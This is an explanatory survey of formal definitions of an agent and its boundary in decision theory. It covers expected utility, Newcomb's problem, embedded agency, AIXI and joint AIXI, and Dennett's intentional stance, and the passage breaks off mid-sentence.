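# Formal definitions of an agent and its boundary in decision theory

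## What decision theory asks of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists all use it. Its modern form goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. The agent is the one who chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the word for an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act.

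Decision theory is enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It is not much help with a bacterium, a company or a thermostat, because we must first settle whether each is an agent and which parts of the world belong to it. Formal definitions of an agent try to answer those two questions mathematically. Sometimes the modeller chooses the boundary. Other definitions define an agent as a system best described by beliefs and goals, a system that would adapt if its actions had different consequences, a body with a physical boundary, or a program that the universe runs. All of them borrow from decision theory, so this section introduces its vocabulary first.

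### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, and an outcome is what follows from an act in a state. The agent has a credence in each state, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher for outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the credences as weights:

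EU(A) = Σ P(s) · u(outcome of A in s), summed over all states s.

Suppose a walker has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. Walking without an umbrella has utility 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while walking with one has utility 7 either way.

| Act | No rain (0.6) | Rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The walker should take it. With a credence in rain below 0.3 she should leave it at home.

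Decision theorists use a representation theorem to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences between acts. Suppose the walker is indifferent between a stroll with the umbrella and a lottery that gives her a 0.7 chance of the dry stroll and a 0.3 chance of the soaking. Then the utility of the umbrella stroll is seven tenths of the way from that of the soaking to that of the dry stroll. Similarly, if she would rather bet on rain than on no rain for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts obey certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. The axioms require, among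 other things, that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences are transitive: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.

Philosophers dispute how much this theorem proves. It shows that an agent can be described as if it maximised expected utility, but not that the agent has credences and utilities inside it. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that such theorems can neither define belief and utility nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. For example, a person who is indifferent between all outcomes may well believe that rain is more likely than not, but no bet could reveal what she believes. Anyone who tries to infer a system's beliefs and goals from its behaviour faces the same difficulty.

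### Observations, actions and policies

Most agents choose repeatedly and learn as they go. The example throughout will be a thermostat, made up of a sensor, a fixed switching rule and a heater in a room. Every minute the sensor reads either "cold" or "warm". The rule turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm".

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers the thermostat and much more complex cases. An interface is a pair of finite sets, the possible actions and the possible observations, each with at least two members. For the thermostat these are {on, off} and {cold, warm}. A history is a sequence of alternating actions and observations. An agent is a function, usually called a policy, that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability for each action. The environment is a function that takes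 any history ending in an action and returns a probability for each observation. Together, the agent and environment determine the probability of every history, so if a utility function scores whole histories, each policy has an expected utility, just as the umbrella did. The thermostat's policy is very simple because it ignores everything but the latest reading.

Abel and colleagues point out that swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The room, for example, takes in "on" and "off" and gives back "cold" and "warm", so it can be treated as the agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses the same interface and treats the two sides as a pair of channels, one that predicts observations from actions and one that predicts actions from observations. The mathematics does not specify which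 side has goals.

Abel and colleagues suggest a stricter test: a system is an agent if and only if its observations can influence it (plasticity) and it can influence its observations (empowerment). But they also prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so whenever the thermostat passes the test, the room does too.

A more detailed account of the loop requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the arrows run from the room's temperature to the sensor reading, then to the switch, the heater, and the room's temperature a minute later. An intervention sets one variable from outside, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the others in place. Seeing the heater on is evidence that the room was cold, but forcing it on by hand is an intervention and gives no evidence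 about how cold the room was, though it will also warm the room.

Description complexity measures how simple an object is by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it and halts. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition under the name algorithmic complexity. A very short program can output a million alternations of "on" and "off", but almost certainly no such program exists for the record of a million coin tosses. The length depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. This constant matters little for long strings, but for something as small as a thermostat's rule, it could be larger than the complexity being measured.

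### Newcomb's problem

The difference between seeing and forcing is why decision theorists disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

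| Choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by P(S | A), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. Suppose the forecast is right 99 times in 100, whichever way the agent chooses, and utility equals dollars. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent should take one. The same conclusion holds for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

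Causal decision theorists weight each outcome by the probability that the state would hold if the agent performed the act. The forecast has already been made, so the choice cannot alter it. If q is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every q, so they conclude that the agent should take both.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that each one-boxer who finds a million would have had a thousand more by taking both boxes. Some also concede that it may be rational to develop a disposition to take one box beforehand, even though taking one box is itself irrational.

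A close relative of the puzzle raises the question of where the agent's boundary lies. Two psychological twins in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, and each knows that the other thinks exactly as they do. Each could treat the other's choice as a fact about the environment, like the weather, or as the same decision happening in two places. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider two robots running the same program after the same experiences. They observe that you might think you control both robots or only one, depending on where you draw the line around "yourself". A dispute that seems to be about probabilities is then partly about what the agent is.

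### Action and agency in philosophy

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to her. The standard answer rests on the work of Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it is roughly that a movement is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will turn it on. If flipping the switch also alerts a burglar, alerting him is her action too, but not an intentional one.

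The phrase "in the right way" is needed because desires and beliefs can cause a movement that the person did not make intentionally. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. A list of the right inner states is therefore not enough without an account of how they produce behaviour.

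The standard theory also looks too demanding for simple organisms, which seem to act without representing anything. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), replace beliefs and desires with three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its dealings with those surroundings. It need not supply all the energy, since a gliding bird acts too, but it must modulate the exchange.
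- Normativity: it regulates those dealings by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

One definition requires an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its activity, and to act according to a norm of its own. Gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets its limits. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement doesn't follow any norm of hers. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a norm, staying at a viable temperature, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, so it is an agent.

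Barandiaran and colleagues argue for the first condition by pointing out that if a system is an individual only because an observer finds it useful to treat it as one, the observer's own individuality must also be explained, and so on without end. To stop this regress, they require an agent to draw its own boundary, as a network of processes that keep one another going and would run down in isolation. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in such self-maintenance, from protocells up to human beings. A thermostat would seem to fall far short, because its parts do not sustain each other and whoever sets the dial chooses the norm it serves. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents that are not alive, but they do not consider regulation alone enough to make a device an agent.

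The regress argument is less than decisive, to my mind's-eye reader or anyone else, against a modeller who only wants a useful description.

Such a modeller can accept that observers are agents of some sort and still ask where it is useful to draw the boundary around a thermostat.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In the loop of actions and observations, the agent is separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. They call such agents dualistic. To choose well, a dualistic agent need only work out the result of each possible action and pick the best, as in the umbrella problem.

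The other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She differs from Alexei in four ways.

She has no well-defined input and output channels. If the world contains a copy of her, or a good enough prediction of her, her choice appears in more than one place, as it does for the twins.

An agent embedded in the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an accurate model of all of it. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts from a list of complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but an embedded agent may be unable to hold even one hypothesis that is true in every detail. Size is not the only obstacle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that even AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has no true hypothesis available if its environment contains another AIXI.

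Some agents can reason about themselves and improve themselves. If such an agent can work out what it is going to do, it has trouble saying what would happen if it did something else.

The agent is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Those parts can break, and some may work against the rest.

In the web version of the essay, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, Demski and Garrabrant apply this to decision theory itself. Anyone who poses a decision problem and asks which agent would do best in it has already divided the universe into an agent-shaped hole and everything else, and they remark that making this division is most of the work.

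The dualistic loop, in which an agent and a separate environment exchange actions and observations, can sometimes correctly describe an embedded agent. Lewandowski and colleagues model such an agent as a small automaton running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. They prove that if the automaton's input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect its internal state over some number of steps, then its exchanges with the rest of the grid are equivalent to those of a policy with a partially observed environment. This condition is strict. A thermostat fails it if damp can get into the wiring and affect the switch without passing through the sensor.

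### Where is the agent in a thermostat?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use a thermostat as their test case and note that one could draw its boundary in several ways. The smallest candidate is the switching rule alone, which receives a reading and returns "on" or "off". If the boundary also includes the sensor, the observation becomes the temperature of the air around the device. If it includes the heater, the action becomes a flow of heat. If it includes the person who set the dial, the thermostat is closer to a tool that person uses than to an agent. Each choice gives a different interface and a different environment, although the physical system is unchanged.

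The thermostat's goal is no easier to determine. It might be to keep the room warm, to make its sensor read "warm", or simply to follow its rule. Abel and colleagues observe that even a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens fits the goal of doing so.

Suppose someone holds a hot-water bottle against the thermostat's sensor on a winter night. The sensor reads "warm", the heater stays off and the room goes cold. An observer who thinks the thermostat wants a warm sensor would predict this, and so would one who thinks that it wants a warm room and that it now falsely believes the room is warm.

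## The boundary taken as given: Savage, Jeffrey and AIXI

Most decision theorists start from a boundary between agent and environment that the modeller has drawn, usually without comment. An engineer designing a thermostat proceeds in the same way. She decides that the input is a temperature reading and the output is a switch setting, then looks for the switching rule that works best. She can do this without settling whether the thermostat's goal is a warm room or a warm sensor.

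### Savage's acts

Savage built the division between agent and world into his mathematics. He starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes, and defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The agent controls only its choice of act.

Every such function counts as an act, whether or not anyone could perform it. The walker with the umbrella faces two states and three outcomes (a dry stroll without the umbrella, a soaking, and a stroll with the umbrella), so there are nine acts. She can perform only two of them. One of the other seven gives her the dry stroll without the umbrella whether or not it rains, and Savage's proof requires her to have preferences about impossible acts like this one too.

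The theory also goes wrong if the act affects the probability of the state. For example, a student deciding whether to study for an exam might take "pass" and "fail" as the states.

| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Do not study | 10 | 2 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so she should not study if she gives passing the same probability whether or not she studies. That conclusion is absurd because studying helps people pass exams. If studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, studying is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

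A modeller can make Savage's framework work here by choosing better states. Suppose the states are that the student would pass either way (probability 0.2), that she would pass only if she studied (0.7), and that she would fail either way (0.1). Studying has no effect on which of these is true, and the expected utilities of the two acts are again 7.2 and 3.6. But the modeller had to know what the student can influence before writing down the states, so that knowledge is an input to the theory. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about this input, since they disagree about whether the forecast may serve as a state.

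### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, dropped the distinction between acts, states and outcomes in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). All three become propositions in a single algebra, meaning a collection that also contains the "not", "and" and "or" combinations of its members. "The student studies" and "the student passes" are then objects of the same kind. Each possible proposition has a probability, and it also has a desirability V:

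V(A) = Σ P(B | A) · V(A and B), summed over a list of propositions B of which exactly one is true.

Jeffrey's formula gives 7.2 and 3.6 for the student without requiring states that she cannot influence, because the weights can differ from act to act. However, it counts a mere correlation in the same way as an influence, so it gives taking one box a higher value than taking both in Newcomb's problem.

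The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, which uses preferences between propositions and needs none of Savage's impossible acts. Its central axiom, averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B whenever the two cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B.

Bolker's theorem is weaker than Savage's because it usually does not determine the probabilities uniquely. For example, two different descriptions can fit a gardener who prefers rain. The first gives her a credence of 1/2 in rain, with desirability 1 for rain and −1 for no rain. The second gives her a credence of 3/4, with desirabilities 2/3 and −2. The average desirability is 0 in both. As long as everything in the first description has a desirability above −2, applying the same transformation to the whole algebra changes none of her preferences. Her preferences determine her credences only if desirabilities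 are unbounded in both directions.

In Jeffrey's framework, "I study" has a probability like any other proposition. Rabinowicz remarks in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that Jeffrey's treatment of acts as just some propositions among others makes it difficult to treat them in a special way. The boundary is then only the modeller's list of propositions the agent can make true at will.

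### Can a deliberator have credences about her own choice?

Several philosophers think Jeffrey went too far here. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of their complaint. The weak thesis is that an agent who is still choosing gives none of her options probability 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Jeffrey held the weak thesis, which is compatible with his theory. P(B | A) is normally the ratio P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 for an act the agent is certain she will not perform. The strong thesis would leave this ratio undefined for every act, though Rabinowicz thinks evidential decision theory could still work if it started from conditional probabilities that are not defined as ratios.

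The main defenders of the strong thesis are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek quotes Spohn's 1977 remark that probably anyone will find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control, and replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

Spohn argues from bets, assuming that a person's probability for an event is her betting rate, the price she would pay for a bet divided by the prize. Suppose she prefers staying in to going out by 4 units of utility. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes out would gain her 5, so she should take it and go out. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she should decline. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, so the ratio does not determine whether she bets, and she has no betting rate for going out. Rabinowicz answers that betting on going out is different from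 deciding to go out, so she should take the first bet only if she is sure that she would then go out, and the weak thesis forbids that certainty.

Levi treats the bet and the act as one choice. If going out is an agent's best option, then going out while holding a bet on it is at least as good as going out without one, even when the bet costs as much as it pays. So she should accept the bet at any price up to the full prize, which makes her probability for going out 1 and her probability for staying in 0. Levi also holds that an option is not available to someone who is certain she will not take it. The only available options would then be the rational ones, and rules of rational choice would never exclude an available option. He concludes that she should not assign probabilities to going out or staying in.

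Rabinowicz rejects the inference from accepting the combination to accepting the bet alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, someone can be willing to go out holding the bet without being willing to buy it on its own. Hájek argues more simply that you can be sure you will choose rationally and still not know what you will choose, because you have not yet worked out which option is rational. Levi kept the thesis in his reply to Rabinowicz, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, but conceded that probabilities for one's own choices are not incoherent in themselves. He held that they cause trouble only for someone who also wants the rules of choice to exclude some options.

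James Joyce, the decision theorist, accepts the worry behind the thesis but denies that it supports a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. But an act's probability is not used to calculate its own expected utility. The student's expected utility of 7.2 is the same whether she thinks she is 10 or 90 per cent likely to study. Hájek also draws on Joyce for the idea that a deliberator's own volition gives her better evidence about her choice than any onlooker has.

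Joyce's reply answers the charge of fallacy, and a ban on credences about one's own acts would also rule out credences about other things. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may have no credence about going to Iraq, he may have none about her worrying either. Nor may he have one about the choice of a twin who he believes will choose as he does. An agent whose world contains copies or predictors of it would therefore lack credences about many events in its environment.

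Rabinowicz shows how easily an agent's other credences can imply a credence about her own act. Suppose the student thinks she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Suppose also that her credence that she will have studied is 9/11 if she passes and 1/9 if she fails. Together, these four numbers imply that her credence in studying is 1/2.

Predicting and deciding are still different activities. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose brain chip lets neuroscientists control her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her prediction that she will walk is based on evidence, whereas a decision to walk would be based on her reasons for walking.

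### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, extends the modeller's boundary to an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. At each step the agent sends out an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. Together, o and r make up a percept. Demski and Garrabrant give the formula in a version where the agent stops at step m. It is easier to read in two parts. The first gives a weight to every complete history:

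w(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. The sum excludes programs whose output conflicts with the percepts so far.

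The second part chooses the action at step k:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ).

The bracket is the total reward still to come. Working from the inside out, the formula adds up the weighted reward over the possible last percepts, takes the best last action, adds up over the percepts before that, and so on back to the present. "Arg max" picks the action that achieves the maximum. A chess player similarly plans her best reply to each possible move, but AIXI averages over the environment's replies according to their weights.

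The expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) defines AIXI's boundary. Every program q takes the actions as inputs, and none predicts them. AIXI therefore has beliefs about what would follow each action but not about which action it will take, much as Spohn and Levi recommend.

### What the fixed boundary makes possible

Drawing the boundary first makes it possible to prove things about learning. If the agent's prior gives the true environment positive weight, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent's predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth with probability 1, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. The environment does not have to stay the same or let the agent recover from mistakes.

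Hutter also proved a relative guarantee about action. According to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, if any policy at all achieves the best possible average reward in the long run in every environment of some class, then the policy that is optimal for a weighted mixture of those environments does so too. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists bandits among the suitable classes. (A bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown odds.)

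The interface is also clear enough in most practical problems. A chess program receives moves and returns moves, and asking whether its opponent's clock is part of the program would add little. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes move the boundary, but they can usually say where they have put it.

AIXI's guarantees about action are weaker than they first appear, because it learns what its own policy leads to and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this by constructing a prior around any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses left, but gives zero reward forever once it presses anything else. Pressing left produces no evidence against this environment, so its weight never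 falls. With rewards between 0 and 1, the weights can be set so that AIXI expects less than 0.01 from pressing anything else. AIXI will then press left for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, however much better the right button would have been.

Such a prior can come from an unlucky choice of the universal computer U. For pure prediction, that choice changes the number of errors only by a constant, but for action it can matter permanently. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Pareto optimality therefore can't show that one policy is better than another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the prior.

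*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how exploration can help an agent perform close to optimally. Its standard requires that, in every environment of a class, the agent's expected future reward eventually stay within ε of what the best policy could expect from the same point. For ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, meets this standard in general. Kim and Lee's agent sometimes acts at random, and it predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. They prove that it can meet the standard for any ε above 0 if its hypotheses include the true distribution of those rewards. Because the rewards depend on the agent's own policy, it still needs a true hypothesis that reflects its own behaviour, even though it has no model of the environment.

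### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI cannot satisfy a condition of that kind about itself. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value without any sign of how close they are. To choose an action, AIXI must compare expected rewards that depend on infinitely many such limits, and no program can do this in general. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

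This is not a problem while the agent stays outside a computable world. But if the world contains a second AIXI, the convergence theorem no longer applies. AIXI may still predict well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Smaller agents have a similar problem. An agent that runs every program for up to a million steps and compares the results needs more than a million steps itself, so it is not one of the programs it has tested.

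AIXI also cannot consider that something might change how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It could learn that rewards stop after someone pours water into its computer, but every hypothesis it has about what happens afterward still treats its later actions as free inputs.

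### Removing the boundary

The obvious repair is to let the hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found little detailed analysis of it. Their "joint AIXI" uses one universal distribution ξ, a weighted mixture of all the distributions over whole histories that a program can approximate from below. To evaluate an action a after a history h, it conditions on the action:

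ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a), where e is the next percept.

Conditioning in this way treats the agent's own action as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses left with probability 0.9 and the left button gives a reward. Under the second, it presses left with probability 0.1 and the left button gives no reward. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, it raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 before any button has produced a reward, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave the weight at 0.5.

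In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), Ortega and Braun object to this kind of updating in agents that draw their actions from a mixture. They compare it to a statistician fitting a model, generating artificial data from it, and then counting that data as further evidence. Their remedy is to treat each action as an intervention, so that only observations change the weights. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) applies the same remedy to sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, when they are used for control.

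An agent is sometimes right to update on its own action. If the environment contains its twin, the agent's choice is evidence about what the twin will do, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts the ability to use such evidence as an advantage. Whether the agent should update depends on whether anything outside it shares the causes of its choice.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment. The action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns to predict the reward under any sequence of actions. For example, if the program that copies the action to the reward has a weight of 2^−20, the mixture can give the correct percept a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times, because the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts can never fall below that weight.

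The joint distribution has no such protection. Using an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities the distribution assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero. Each reward repeats the action before it, yet the distribution never settles on predicting this with confidence. The sequence of actions must be uncomputable, and an adversary has to choose it to make the predictions fail.

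The failure has a fairly technical source. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents the possibility that the history ends. Normalization removes this remainder by dividing each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized distribution does learn every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts whatever the agent does, which includes the copying environment. So on the troublesome sequence, ξ must assign the missing probability to the history ending, not to the wrong reward.

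They doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. The theorem would not cover even a thermostat whose sensor misreads one time in a hundred.

Another mixture they mention keeps the joint hypotheses but changes their weights only when percepts arrive, much as Ortega and Braun recommend. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as ordinary AIXI's mixture does, so it learns the copying environment without normalization. The hypotheses may then predict actions freely, but the updating rule still distinguishes actions from percepts.

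Both theorems about joint AIXI allow for the worst possible actions, but a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They cannot simply reuse the usual convergence proof, because joint AIXI's actions do not come from the distribution it believes in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that joint AIXI is probably too hard to compute to appear in its own hypotheses, so its history with even a simple environment may lie outside them. Reflective AIXI avoids this problem by using a larger hypothesis class that includes the agent itself.

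## Agents as systems best described by beliefs and goals

AIXI is an agent by construction because Hutter wrote its goal and hypotheses into a formula. Nobody has written down a mouse's goals, so we can judge whether it is an agent only from its behaviour and perhaps its internal workings. For such cases, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is a good way to predict what it will do.

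### Dennett's intentional stance

In what Dennett calls the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to capture an undefended queen, though she knows nothing about its circuits.

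Dennett argues that attributing beliefs to a system can capture a real pattern in the world. In *True Believers* (1981) he imagines Martians who can predict people from physics alone. They foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes to order some shares, but they miss the pattern because they do not see that quite different movements would have placed the same order. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he counts a pattern as real if someone could use it to describe the data in fewer bits than a full listing takes. His example is a Game of Life configuration big enough to play chess. An observer who recognises the chess player can predict it by looking for good moves, which takes far less work than computing every cell, though she will sometimes be wrong.

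Dennett thinks that if describing an agent as having beliefs and goals reliably predicts its behavior in enough situations, there is no further question about whether it really has those beliefs. This gives him an answer to the complaint that representation theorems show only that an agent can be described as if it had credences and utilities.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot of its behavior. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the reading is low" and "keep the room near the set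 temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

One objection is that anyone can give a rock the goal of staying where it is, and if that makes the rock an agent, the definition excludes nothing.

### Goals against reflexes

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. Their observer watches a system receive inputs x and produce outputs y, and compares two families of hypotheses. A "device" hypothesis d is a rule that gives output probabilities directly from the history. An "agent" hypothesis consists of a utility function u and the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for it. Each family predicts with a weighted average of its members:

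M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x) and M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x),

where π_u is the policy of a system that pursues u but errs at some unknown rate. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The device hypotheses let its next move depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell ahead, which still allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each family of hypotheses assigned to the whole path. Lower is better, and a score lower by 2.3 means the path was ten times as probable under that family.

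| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as it needed was still classified as an agent, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The triangle that changed goals was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to switch. With a fixed goal, its agent score was 92.1 and the comparison favored the device hypotheses.

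For the random walk, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, but modeling the walk as rolls of a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The formula only compares the two families with each other, so it can give one a high probability even when both predict worse than chance.

The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If the observer considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight, as in AIXI's prior, some of those programs contain a general planner and a goal. Any agent description can then be rewritten as a device description by adding the planner, which takes a fixed number of bits however long the observer watches. An observer with unlimited computing power, like Dennett's Martians, would therefore gain only a limited amount from the intentional stance.

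Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. Agent hypotheses would not be penalized for the time spent planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, which is rather ad hoc. They accept that the probability that a system is an agent is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a similar claim about agency in general.

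### Internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows exactly how the system works inside, and ask whether its internal states could consistently stand for beliefs. They do not compare predictions.

Their system is a machine that has an internal state m, gives an output ω(m) that depends only on that state, receives an input i, and moves to a new state m′. The observer supplies a decision problem, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has hidden states h, a reward for each hidden state and action, and a probability κ(h′, i | h, a) that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. The observer also supplies an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

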